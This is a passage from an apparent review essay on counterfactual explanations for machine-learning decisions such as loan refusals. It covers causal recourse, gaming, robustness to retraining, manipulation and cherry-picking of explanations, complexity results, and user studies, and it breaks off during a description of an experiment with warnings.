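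Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who makes the changes in a counterfactual explanation will in general end up in exactly the situation it describes only if the changed features do not affect any others. They conclude that if those features do affect others, the explanation cannot guarantee her a better decision. She may still get one, since by the savings equation a rise of 6 gives her a score of 51.2, more than she needs. But without a causal model, she cannot tell whether the recommended changes are larger than necessary or too small.

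Their alternative searches for the *action* that takes the least effort and leads to approval once its effects are taken into account. They tried it on German credit data, with age, the amount of credit and the repayment period among the features. For a man of 32 who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary method's advice was to wait six years, while theirs was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Among 50 rejected people, the ordinary advice took on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another.

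The result was bound to favour the new method, which minimises effort and can choose the ordinary advice whenever that works and takes the least effort. The sizes of the savings in effort are right only if the causal equations are correct, and Karimi and colleagues estimated those by fitting straight lines to the data.

A causal model also helps with features that people cannot change directly. An applicant can't choose a better credit score, but paying off a debt may improve it. The method can forbid direct changes to the credit score and still count this indirect improvement. It can also represent a gift from an aunt as an addition to what the applicant already saves, so that its advice doesn't assume the applicant stops saving.

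Karimi and colleagues admit that people rarely know the true causal model. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee a better decision without the full model. Someone who knows only which features affect which, and not by how much, can still give advice that succeeds with high probability.

### Approval without better prospects

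The first bank's formula has a loophole. The applicant could borrow 7.5 from another lender and put the money in her savings account. Her savings would rise to 17.5 and her debt to 37.5, giving her a score of 40 + 17.5 − 7.5 = 50. The bank would approve her, but she would be no richer and would owe interest on the new loan. Savings may predict repayment partly because thrifty people both save and repay, but savings she had borrowed would not show that she is thrifty.

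A causal model of her finances doesn't close this loophole, because a search for the easiest route to approval may well find it. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) therefore distinguish between acceptance (a better decision from the model) and improvement (a better outcome in reality). In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops may get an infected visitor admitted without curing him.

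Let $\hat{L} = 1$ mean that the model approves someone and $L = 1$ that she would in fact repay. Karimi and colleagues' approach, in its probabilistic form, looks for the cheapest action $a$ that makes approval likely enough for a person with features $x$:

$$\min_a \; c(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\hat{L} = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge r$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the action and $r$ the required probability. König and colleagues put the real outcome in place of the decision:

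$$\min_a \; c(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(L = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge r$$

This search recommends only changes to causes of repayment, because every action takes some effort and only changing a cause can make repayment more likely.

The applicant also wants the loan. König and colleagues show that improvement brings approval with it if the model's scores stay accurate after people act. Suppose the model scores people by their probability of repaying and approves scores above $t$. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that someone who takes the advice will repay, and $\eta$ the probability that the model approves her. Her score is at most 1 if the model approves her and at most $t$ if it doesn't. Her average score, $\gamma$, is therefore at most $\eta + (1 - \eta)t$, which rearranges to

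$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, the chance of approval is at least 0.9.

König and colleagues compared their new method with ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse on four artificial datasets whose causal structure they knew, with 200 people in each of ten runs. One dataset predicted programmers' skill from causes such as a university degree and from signs such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, while the new method recommended a degree or more experience. Wherever people could game the model by changing such signs, almost nobody who followed the two older methods improved the outcome it was predicting. The new method's advice also kept working when the researchers trained another model on the same data, but the other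 methods' advice seldom did. These results assume correct causal knowledge, which the researchers gave to the methods and which a real bank would have to find.

Following the advice also takes more effort, since a degree takes years and a program can generate GitHub activity overnight. An applicant might reasonably prefer the easier route. König and colleagues answer that a bank that promises to accept applicants who take this route commits itself to wrong decisions, and that without such a promise the applicant's effort may be wasted. In a footnote, they acknowledge that gaming can be justified when a model's task is morally questionable.

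Improvement-focused advice can leave out what someone needs to contest a decision. If living in postcode group 1 doesn't make people repay, the advice will never mention postcodes, even if they count heavily in the model's formula. König and colleagues accept this drawback and hold that explanations for contesting a decision should be faithful to the model and fairly complete, while advice should be selective and faithful to the real process. In their example, a model denies a man entry to an event because it associates his country of origin with Covid. Along with the advice, they would show him an ordinary counterfactual explanation that mentions the country.

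### When many people follow the advice

When a bank retrains its model, the new data include people who followed the advice. Suppose the bank approves any profile for which at least 80 per cent of borrowers repay. Of 100 past customers with an income of 40, savings of 17.5 and a debt of 37.5, 85 repaid. Then 100 others reach the same profile by borrowing, and 60 of them repay. The repayment rate is now 145 out of 200, or 72.5 per cent, so the retrained model rejects everyone with this profile, including people who saved the money themselves.

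König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study when advice undermines itself like this. They prove that advice stays valid if, given a person's new features, the advice she followed provides no further information about her real outcome. The borrowed savings violate this condition, because knowing that the money was borrowed makes repayment look less likely. Advice can fail because it changes features that are only signs of the outcome, or because such features influenced which advice the person received. In their experiments, ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often became invalid, while improvement-focused advice stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

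### Realistic changes and what they hide

Researchers often require that the altered input be plausible, meaning it resembles a case that could really occur. Zhang (2025) argues in *On Plausible Counterfactual Explanations in XAI* that this requirement is in tension with another common one, causality.

The loan example shows one source of tension. Suppose the application also includes job grade, which the formula doesn't use. Nearly everyone in the applicant's firm who earns 46 is in grade 4, and she is in grade 3. A realistic explanation would be "With an income of 46 and a grade 4 job, we would have approved your loan." She would naturally conclude that both affected the decision. The bank could discover that job grade had no effect by changing it back to 3 and running the model again, but the plausibility requirement excludes inputs like this, where someone in grade 3 earns 46.

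The model that returns the first of two equal inputs is the extreme case. Its only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and comparing them can't show which of the two values the model uses. Changing (0, 0) to the unrealistic input (1, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the model uses the first value.

Unrealistic inputs also have a drawback. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) observes that LIME changes features independently and so tests a model on combinations unlike its training data, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. This doesn't matter for a simple formula. For a neural network, testing an odd combination still shows how the program handles it, but perhaps little about how the program treats real applicants. Odd inputs are therefore acceptable for checking whether the program uses job grade at all, but realistic ones are better for an applicant looking for a target.

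*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a method that splits a feature's total effect on a prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. If the applicant's income rises by 5 and her savings rise by 1 as a result, income contributes 5 points directly and 1 point through savings. An explanation that gave both figures could be realistic about her life and accurate about the formula. But the split requires causal knowledge, whereas judging plausibility requires only knowing which features tend to occur together.

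Some recent methods deliberately work with this weaker knowledge. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, a method developed with an email marketing company that wanted to know how to change campaigns a model had flagged as unwanted. DANCE learns links between features from data or takes them from experts, and represents them as linear relations or as probabilities, such as a probability of zero that a man is pregnant. Its search adds up penalties for missing the desired output, changing too much, changing too many features, offering explanations that are too alike, and breaking the links. On 140 datasets, it matched or outperformed existing methods on several criteria.

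Bobek and colleagues say they treat the links as plausibility constraints, not as universally valid causal models. So if DANCE suggests an income of 45 and savings of 11, a customer learns that someone with those figures would get the loan and isn't unusual, but not that earning 45 would bring her savings to 11, since income and savings may go together for other reasons.

Penalising broken links can also exclude good advice. Karimi and colleagues criticised an earlier method by Divyat Mahajan and colleagues for this. The method penalises any feature whose value departs from what its causes would produce. A gift from an aunt makes savings depart from the savings equation, so the method discourages it. The method favours changes to features that have no causes in the model, which are often age, gender and birthplace. DANCE would presumably penalise the gift too, if it had learned a link between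 income and savings.

### Backtracking to a realistic applicant

Another way to keep a counterfactual realistic is to let it backtrack to a different past, which Lewis did not allow. Suppose the applicant had had savings of 16. If the savings had come from her aunt's gift, her score would have been 50. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps the savings equation intact. If her personal amount stays at 2, her income must have been 70, because 0.2 × 70 + 2 = 16. Her score would then have been 80.

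Such an applicant could exist, because their values satisfy every equation. But most of the extra points come from income, as they do when the bank merely observes high savings. Anyone who heard "with savings of 16 you would have scored 80" would greatly overestimate how much savings affect the score.

Backtracking also involves choosing which past facts to change. One could keep her income at 40 and suppose that her personal amount was 8 instead of 2, which brings the score back to 50. A program that backtracks therefore needs a measure of which background facts are easiest to change, just as an ordinary search needs a distance between inputs. The result can describe a successful applicant like her, but it cannot show what her savings entry contributed to the refusal.

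### Is the true causal model necessary?

Karimi's 2026 paper makes a much more general claim: explainable AI is "causality in disguise", and its persistent disagreements come from neglecting the causal model that governs the system in question. He divides the field's aims into six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs?
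4. How do the model's internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did the model make this decision for this input?
6. Why would the decision have differed if the input had been different?

He then presents two theorems. The first is that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. The second is that it is also necessary, because any model that differs from it in an equation or in the distribution of its background factors will get at least one answer wrong.

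The first theorem follows almost directly from Karimi's definition of an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts. A structural causal model determines observations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, so anyone who has the true model can derive the matching answers. They may not understand those answers, however. Karimi writes that a perfect causal model of individual pixels would be unhelpful until somebody translated it into concepts that people use.

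The second theorem relies on an assumption. Write $Q(M)$ for the answer that a causal model $M$ gives to question $Q$. Karimi assumes that for any two different causal models $M$ and $\hat{M}$ in the class he considers, at least one of the six questions satisfies

$$Q(M) \ne Q(\hat{M})$$

Now let $M$ be the true model. By definition, the correct answer to $Q$ is $Q(M)$, so $\hat{M}$ gets that question wrong, which is what the theorem states. The longer proof describes ways in which causal models can disagree, but the assumption already guarantees that they do.

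The assumption is also doubtful unless one restricts the class of models. Suppose one economist measures the personal amount in the savings equation in pounds and another measures it in thousands of pounds. Their equations and their distributions for the personal amount differ, but they agree about everybody's income and savings, and about what any pay rise or gift would do. Their answers to the second question differ only in the units they use to describe the underlying factor. Karimi correctly points out that two causal models can fit the same observations and still disagree about interventions because an arrow is reversed, but this doesn't cover models like the economists', which agree about interventions.

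Even if we grant the assumption, the theorem is about answering *all six* questions, so it doesn't follow that any particular one requires the true model. If the bank's staff wrongly believe that savings cause income, they may give bad answers about where their data came from and bad advice about pay rises. But they can still type 46 into the income box, get a score of 50, and correctly answer the sixth question about the program.

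Karimi recognises that a question may concern the causal model of the world or that of the AI system, but his necessity proof blurs this distinction. He argues that explaining how a model transforms inputs into outputs requires causal information. His argument assumes that we have only observed data about the model's inputs and outputs, and he warns of hidden common causes and reversed causation. An outsider who has only records of past applications faces these problems, but the bank can run the model on any input, so the program it owns is already the causal model needed to answer the question.

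Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the theorems define an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers rarely reach but can use to measure progress. That is a reasonable use for a definition, but it gives no independent evidence that existing explanations fail. He also concedes that finding the true causal model from data may be as hard as the original problem, and that explanations based on correlation may suffice for detecting patterns or biases. He writes that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the person wants to do with it. Someone has to run the bank's program to tell an applicant which entries led to her refusal, and also has to know how she saves to tell her whether a pay rise of 5 will be enough.

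## Tests of counterfactual methods on trained classifiers

Researchers have run counterfactual searches on many trained classifiers and found a long list of faults in the resulting explanations. The worst fault would be naming a feature that had no effect on the output. An explanation can also name a real cause but be fragile, untypical of the model or useless to its reader.

### Pockets without data

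A classifier returns an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Among those unfamiliar inputs, it can have pockets, which are small regions where the output flips for no good reason. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses people like our applicant at every income up to 45,000 except 43,000, and no past customer had similar figures. The statement "With 3,000 more income, we would have approved your loan" would then be true.

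Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a path of small steps connects it to a correctly classified training example without the output changing. For each test case, they measured the distance to the nearest correctly classified training example from another class and sampled random inputs within that distance. They then checked which samples classified differently from the test case had such a path. They tested random forests of 200 trees on data about iris flowers, Boston house prices, criminal reoffending and an artificial pattern, and also a support vector classifier on the house prices. Depending on the data and the classifier, between 29 and 81 per cent of cases had an unjustified counterfactual nearby, with the worst results on the reoffending data.

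Actual search methods produced unjustified counterfactuals less often than this suggests. Laugel and colleagues ran three of them on the most exposed cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94 to 98 per cent of the results were still justified. The lowest figure was 63 per cent, on the iris data.

The income entry is a cause in the model even when the counterfactual lies in a pocket, since entering 43 changes the output. But the applicant will naturally take the letter as a guide to how the bank treats people with higher incomes, and the bank will refuse her if her income reaches 44. Pockets are also a problem for Baron's complete list of causes, which would have to include features that matter only in some pocket alongside features that determine most decisions, without distinguishing between them.

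### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, such as pictures altered to fool image classifiers, come from the same kind of search as counterfactual explanations. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard the two as formally equivalent and trace the difference to what the features mean. People understand what an income is, but not a list of altered pixel values. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on how much the methods' results can differ, and check these bounds on several real datasets.

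Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects to equating the two because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as the picture closest to a given 3 that it correctly reads as a 9. He also does not think that meaningful features distinguish the two. In his loan example, an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which is an adversarial change to a feature that people understand.

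Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from other counterfactuals by whether the input is misclassified. Misclassification depends on what a picture really shows, so this distinction has no bearing on what caused the output. If altering a few pixels turns "turtle" into "rifle", those pixels are still causes in the model, though they suggest no rule that a person could apply to the next picture. A loan decision that depends on an applicant's pets does suggest such a rule. The applicant can't do much with this information honestly, but the bank's developers can learn from it that their model depends on something it should ignore.

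Freiesleben mentions a smaller difference that matters more for causation. An adversarial example only has to be close to the original, while a counterfactual has to be as close as possible. If a search stops at a merely close example, the result may include a change of gender that made no difference, and the reader will take gender for a cause. This is the same problem as the idle shoe size, and here the explanation is actually wrong about causes.

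### Searches that stop too early

Many programs miss the closest change because they start from the applicant's data, move step by step in whichever direction improves the result, and stop when no small step helps. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest owner can exploit this. They trained neural networks to classify accurately while making the search end equally far from the starting data for two groups of people, but much closer for the favoured group after a small fixed shift in that group's data. In one illustration, the shift adds half a year to a man's age.

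"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" reports tests of four search methods on two datasets, one used to predict violent crime in American communities and the other containing German credit records. The networks were trained so that a small, specific shift in the input would bring a better prediction much closer for the favoured group. With the method of Wachter and colleagues on the crime data, the average distance to a better prediction before the shift was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen equal treatment. After the shift, the distance for the other communities was 1.8. Across all methods and both datasets, the shift reduced the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. The manipulated networks were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than networks trained normally.

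The distant and nearby counterfactuals both change the output, so both are true. But the distant one is wrongly presented as the smallest change, which makes these explanations a poor measure of whether a model treats two groups alike. Because the distant counterfactuals are not the closest, they may also include changes that aren't needed to alter the output. Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise to the search's starting point cut the advantage on the crime data to 1.2 times, though accuracy fell to about 75 per cent. This trick would not work on a complete list of causes, because the list doesn't depend on where a search begins.

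### When the bank retrains its model

The applicant may need a year to raise her income, and by then the bank may have a new model. Suppose the new model multiplies income by 0.98 instead of 1. At an income of 46 her score is 45.08 + 10 − 6 = 49.08, and the bank refuses her again. An income of 47 would have been enough under both models.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained small neural networks on data about breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit, and generated counterfactuals with eight methods, six of them designed to survive changes to the model. They tested every counterfactual on 200 altered versions of its network, using eight kinds of alteration that included retraining on resampled data, training from a new random start, and slightly changing the weights. The table gives results for five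 of the configurations they tested. BetaRCE searches for a change that works across a set of sampled models, and RobX moves the counterfactual towards a training example in a stable region.

| Method | Counterfactuals that still worked, by dataset | Average distance, credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52–68% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training example | 82–95% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97–99% | 0.92 |
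| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9–100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

The ordinary search did badly even though the alterations to the classifier were mild. Retraining on resampled data changed the most predictions, and that was only about 5 per cent. The search did badly because the closest counterfactual sits right at the edge of approval, like a score of exactly 50 when 50 is needed, so a tiny shift of that edge can undo it.

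A robustness guarantee covers only the kind of change it was designed for. The APΔS method guarantees that its counterfactuals will survive small changes to the classifier's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94 per cent survived such changes, but only 11 per cent survived retraining from a new random start. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) reports that both ordinary and robust counterfactuals lose validity when the data keep changing and the classifier keeps learning, and proposes repairing old explanations after each update.

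The first letter could still be right about causes, because it described the model that refused her, and a later model can't change what caused that refusal. The bank could have served her better by naming a higher income, but robustness has a drawback here too. A method that moves every entry towards some successful customer's figures may change entries unnecessarily, and then there is no guarantee that each named feature is a cause. A complete list would also be complete for only one version of the model, so the bank would have to compile it again after every update.

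The instability of counterfactual explanations across random seeds is a better argument against reading them as statements about the world. Whether income affects repayment does not depend on the seed a bank used to train its model.

### Different methods, different answers

Even with a fixed model, the explanation depends on the counterfactual method. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying explanations. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), experiments show that even very similar methods can change quite different features.

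Two different counterfactuals about the same decision can both be true. "With 6,000 more income" and "with an address in group 1" are both true of the first bank. Disagreement between methods therefore shows that each gives a selection of the true counterfactuals, but it is not evidence that any method names a false cause. The bank can then choose the selection it likes.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a lender refuses a loan to a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The lender's program finds five counterfactuals. The lender has said that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so it should report that a man earning €28,000 would have got the loan, which changes two features. To avoid mentioning gender, it announces a different rule, the shortest distance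 after rescaling the features. This rule selects an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31, at a distance of 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the explanation that mentions gender. The new rule is reasonable in itself, and an outsider can't tell that the lender picked it after seeing the results.

Hinns and colleagues asked whether an auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations with full, partial or no access to the procedure. Detection was extremely limited even with full access, because explanations that were not cherry-picked varied so much in closeness, realism and number of changes that the cherry-picked ones did not stand out. An auditor who reruns the stated procedure and gets the same explanation learns only that the procedure can produce it.

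Benchmarks have not settled which method is best. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, attribute unstable rankings to studies using different data splits, models and definitions of the same measure. They used one protocol for 14 methods and 18 datasets. Most methods for individual cases achieved perfect validity (the altered input always got the desired output), so the comparison depends on how close, short and realistic the explanations are. The comparison doesn't measure whether each change in an explanation was needed, although a causal claim requires that check.

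### Five kinds of counterfactual

Some of the disagreement is about what a counterfactual explanation should be. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) propose nine axioms and prove which ones a single method can satisfy together. For example, no method can always give an answer, mention only values the person actually has, and guarantee that any change to those values would reverse the decision. The compatible axioms lead to five kinds of counterfactual. "Necessary reasons" are present values whose absence would change the decision, and "sufficient reasons" are values whose presence would change it. "Global" reasons hold for everyone who gets the same decision. Local sufficient reasons are "sceptical" if they would change the decision whatever the other values are, and "credulous" if they need only change it when the other values stay the same.

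The first bank's formula gives a different answer for almost every kind. Let all sums of money run from 0 to 99:

| Kind | What it tells the applicant | Her case |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Nobody without this value gets a refusal | none exists |
| Local necessary | Any other value here, with the rest unchanged, would have meant approval | postcode group 0 |
| Global sufficient | Nobody with these values gets a refusal | income 60 and savings 10 |
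| Local sufficient, sceptical | The same, using only values she doesn't have now | income 70 |
| Local sufficient, credulous | With this value and the rest unchanged, the bank would have approved | income 46 |

An income of 70 is enough for anybody to be approved, because even with no savings and a debt of 99 the score is 70 − 19.8 = 50.2. Her postcode is a necessary reason for the refusal, because the only alternative is group 1, where she would score 54 and be approved. Her income is not a necessary reason, since the bank would still have refused her at 39. If the formula ignored postcodes, the refusal would have no necessary reason.

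Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods return credulous sufficient reasons, the least demanding kind. For this applicant, a method built to find local necessary reasons would have reported the feature that the usual search leaves out. A bank that promises a "complete list" must therefore specify what the list contains. A complete list of her necessary reasons has one entry, while Baron's list, which counts a feature if *some* other value changes the output, has all four features.

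### How hard it is to find them all

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, make the demand for completeness precise. On one reading of Lewis, a counterfactual explanation should mention every closest input with a different output, where the closest inputs are those with the fewest features changed. For our applicant, incomes of 46, 47, 48 and so on are all equally close, as are savings of 16 or more, a debt of zero and an address in group 1. Such an explanation can be exponentially long, or infinite if amounts can take any value. A short description like "any income from 46 up" can sometimes replace the full list.

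Listing groups of features instead of values makes the task smaller, and a theorem from 2020 gives a way to check the list. The list should contain every group of features that could change the decision, provided no smaller part of the group could do so. If the list is complete, then holding any one feature from each group at its actual value ensures that changing the remaining features cannot change the decision. Suppose the bank lists income, savings and debt as three groups of one feature each. Changing the postcode while holding all three fixed gives a score of 54, which changes the decision, so the list is missing a group.

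For a neural network, the difficult part is proving that nothing would change the decision. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* collects results on how computing time grows with the size of the problem. Finding a closest counterfactual is fast for a single decision tree or a weighted sum with a threshold. For common neural networks and ensembles of trees it is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Listing all the counterfactuals is fast for a decision tree. For models in which raising a feature can only push the decision one way, finding one counterfactual is easy but listing them all is still hard.

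The survey adds proofs that even approximate answers are hard to find in the worst case. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' objective. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and models that classify by the nearest examples. The proofs encode a logic puzzle in the model, so a fast and reliable search would also solve the puzzle.

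These theorems concern yes-or-no inputs and the hardest possible models, so a bank's actual model may be much easier to analyze. They also do not cover individual explanations. Checking that a proposed change alters the output takes one run of the model, even if the change was hard to find, but Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking whether it is the *closest* such change is hard in general. A bank can therefore easily confirm that the features it names are causes, but may be unable to confirm that it has named them all. A bank that must promise a complete list has a good reason to use a decision tree.

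Ignatiev and colleagues offer explanations that give more than one altered input but less than the full list. Each names the entries to change and the entries that must stay the same, which implies that the rest may vary freely. In their experiments on tree ensembles and neural networks, a program found such explanations efficiently, and they generally changed no more features than explanations from popular methods. The first bank could write, "With an income of 46 and the same savings and debt, we would have approved you at any address." This sentence is correct and guarantees more than the original letter. Yet an applicant could easily read "at any address" to mean that her address had played no part in the refusal, even though an address in group 1 would have got her the loan.

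### Measures that stand in for a reader

The researchers in these tests measured distances, survival rates and numbers of changed features, but did not have anyone read the explanations. Some of these measures rest on guesses about what people prefer. Furman and colleagues assume that simpler explanations are better, so they reward those that change few features. Amgoud and Cooper judge that necessary reasons suit people best, because psychologists have found that people like short explanations, but they did not test the five kinds on anyone.

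A program can establish that the counterfactual "6,000 more income" is true, closest and likely to remain true after retraining, but not how an applicant will interpret it. She may think that her savings didn't count, that higher incomes cause repayment, or that the bank has told her everything. A program also can't establish whether a fragile or untypical explanation would still help her predict the model better than no explanation at all. To learn that, researchers have to show people the explanations and ask them what the model would do next.

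## Experiments on what people learn from counterfactual explanations

Researchers have proposed over a hundred ways of generating counterfactual explanations but have seldom tested them on people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on the subject. Only 21 per cent of those papers included any test with users, and about 7 per cent tested a specific property of the proposed method.

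### Over or under the limit

Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people online to try an imaginary phone app called SafeLimit, which judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty.

Participants first judged 40 cases, answering "over the limit", "under the limit" or "don't know". After each answer, they saw the app's decision with one of three texts. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and rated their satisfaction and trust on scales from 8 to 40.

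| Group | People | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group scored reliably higher than the control group, but by fewer than four correct answers out of 80. The causal group did not differ reliably from either group.

People improved between the first 40 cases and the second 40, but only on gender and stomach fullness, and the type of explanation made no reliable difference to their improvement. Both features have only two possible values, whereas drinking time took 60 values in the study. This is discouraging for explanations of loan decisions, because income, savings and debt can also take many values.

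The counterfactual group was clearly more satisfied and more trusting than the causal group, but not reliably more so than the control group. The control group's text explained nothing, so a satisfaction score of 26 out of 40 is weak evidence of understanding. Baron's distinction between perceived and genuine understanding predicts this sort of gap.

This experiment doesn't settle whether people need causal information, because both the causal and the counterfactual explanations supplied it. "Because he drank 4 units" and "if he had drunk 3 units instead" identify the same cause in the model, and the second also gives a value that would have changed the decision. Warren and colleagues expected this extra information to make the counterfactual group more accurate than the causal group, but they did not detect such an effect.

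### The same cases under unfamiliar names

Most adults know that a person who drinks more is more likely to be over the limit, so they can predict many of SafeLimit's decisions without learning anything from the app. Four later experiments, with 720 participants in total, addressed this by adding a second app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. It used SafeLimit's cases with the same numbers but new labels, such as pH instead of units of alcohol. Participants read 16 decisions with either counterfactual or causal explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then judged 16 new cases.

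In the first experiment, participants had to predict the app's decisions. They got 66 per cent right for alcohol and 56 per cent for chemicals, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but their predictions were no more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones.

In the second experiment, participants decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactual explanations agreed with the app more often overall, but this advantage held only for safe cases, and people did better with causal explanations when the case was dangerous. In both kinds of case, the more useful explanation was the one that mentioned the danger, whether actual or hypothetical. If this pattern carries over to loans, where refusal is the bad outcome, the causal explanation "because your income was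 40" might help a refused applicant more than the counterfactual "with an income of 46".

The last two experiments reversed all the decisions and explanations. An explanation might now imply that drinking *less* would have put someone over the limit. After 16 such cases, people correctly predicted the alcohol app's decisions only 42 or 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. For chemicals, they scored 52 or 53 per cent. With alcohol, they seem to have kept predicting what a sensible app would decide, despite the explanations they had read.

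Part of the 66 per cent in the first experiment must therefore reflect what people already knew about drinking. Loan applicants also have beliefs about banks, so if a bank's model has learned something odd, such as ignoring savings once income passes 50, a few explanations may not overcome an applicant's expectation that more money always helps.

### Should Tom buy an office plant?

The experiments so far tested beliefs about what a system would decide. Tešić and Hahn tested beliefs about the world that the system describes. They asked people to imagine that a friend, Tom, wanted advice on raising his salary, and to consider nine features:

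- education level and working in the private or public sector, which plausibly affect pay;
- hours of sleep, owning a smart watch and owning an office plant, the last two of which seem irrelevant to it;
- expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, several skiing trips a year and renting a penthouse, which look more like results of high pay than causes of it.

In the first experiment, 93 people formed three groups:

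| Group | People | What they read about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | Nothing |
| Prediction | 31 | It uses these features, and it predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000 |
| Explanation | 32 | The same, plus a counterfactual explanation for each feature |

The explanations all had the same form. One was that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

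Everyone then answered three questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100: whether employees with the feature also tend to have higher salaries, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature in the hope of raising his salary. The first question measures how well people think the feature predicts pay. Only someone who thinks the feature causes higher pay has a good reason to recommend it. To discourage people from thinking about expense, Tešić and Hahn sometimes added that Tom had the necessary resources.

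On the first question, people who knew that an AI system used the features judged them to be better predictors of salary than the control group did, and reading the explanations made no reliable further difference. On the third question, knowing about the system's prediction had no reliable effect on people's recommendations, but the explanation group recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. If the explanations had no effect, differences this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

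Ratings for education and sector did not rise reliably, perhaps because they were already high. The effect came from the other seven features, including the plant and the penthouse. Tešić and Hahn calculated that the effect was relatively small.

### A false belief about salaries, not about the model

Every explanation the participants read was true of the imaginary system. If Tom buys a plant, the system predicts a higher salary for him. But the plant doesn't raise his actual salary, which his employer sets without considering the prediction. Anyone who recommends buying the plant to earn more has wrongly assumed that whatever raises the prediction also raises the salary.

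Salary is a good choice of example because Tom gains nothing from a higher predicted salary unless his actual salary also rises. Had Tešić and Hahn used a loan, the recommendations would have been hard to interpret, since an applicant who changes an entry in the bank's formula may get the loan whether or not the change makes her more likely to repay.

Participants were not asked whether a plant would change the system's prediction, a question the explanation group should have answered with yes. So the experiment supports the narrower complaint that people given true information about a model draw conclusions from it about something else, but not the claim that counterfactual explanations mislead people about the model.

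It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the counterfactual form. The prediction group read that they did not know how important each feature was to the system, while the explanation group learned that each one was important enough to reverse the prediction by itself. A plain statement that the office plant counts heavily in the system's prediction might have produced the same recommendations. To find out, researchers would need a fourth group that reads such a statement.

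Tešić and Hahn expect an effect at least as large in topics that people know less well. Recommendations for the plant, the smart watch and the haircuts rose even though people thought these features were poor predictors of salary, and in an unfamiliar topic they may think most features are poor predictors. Tešić and Hahn also suspect that explanations that change several features at once would have less influence than their own, which changed one feature each, because people find simple explanations more convincing.

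### What a warning can correct

In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn repeated the design with 271 new participants and gave half of them a warning. The explanation group's warning stated that AI systems learn correlations in data, that the features might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about correlations. Participants saw the warning at the start and again before the questions.

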